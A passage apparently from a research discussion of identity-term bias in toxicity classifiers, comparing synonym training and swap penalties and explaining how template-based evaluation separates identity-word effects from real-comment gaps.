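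Synonym training fits this pattern less well, because it narrowed gaps even though few of its pairs crossed groups. It may have made the models rely less on any single word, including identity words. It may also have made the convolutional network flag very little.

An evaluator of a text model can separate the effect of an identity word from the effect of the words around it. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) measures each group's excess errors within the same sentence template, where only the identity term varies. Measuring the group gap on real comments too shows how much of it the templates miss. If a swap penalty removes the gap on templates but not on real comments, the remaining gap comes from what people write about each group or from how annotators labelled those comments. A stronger penalty on identity words is unlikely to remove it.
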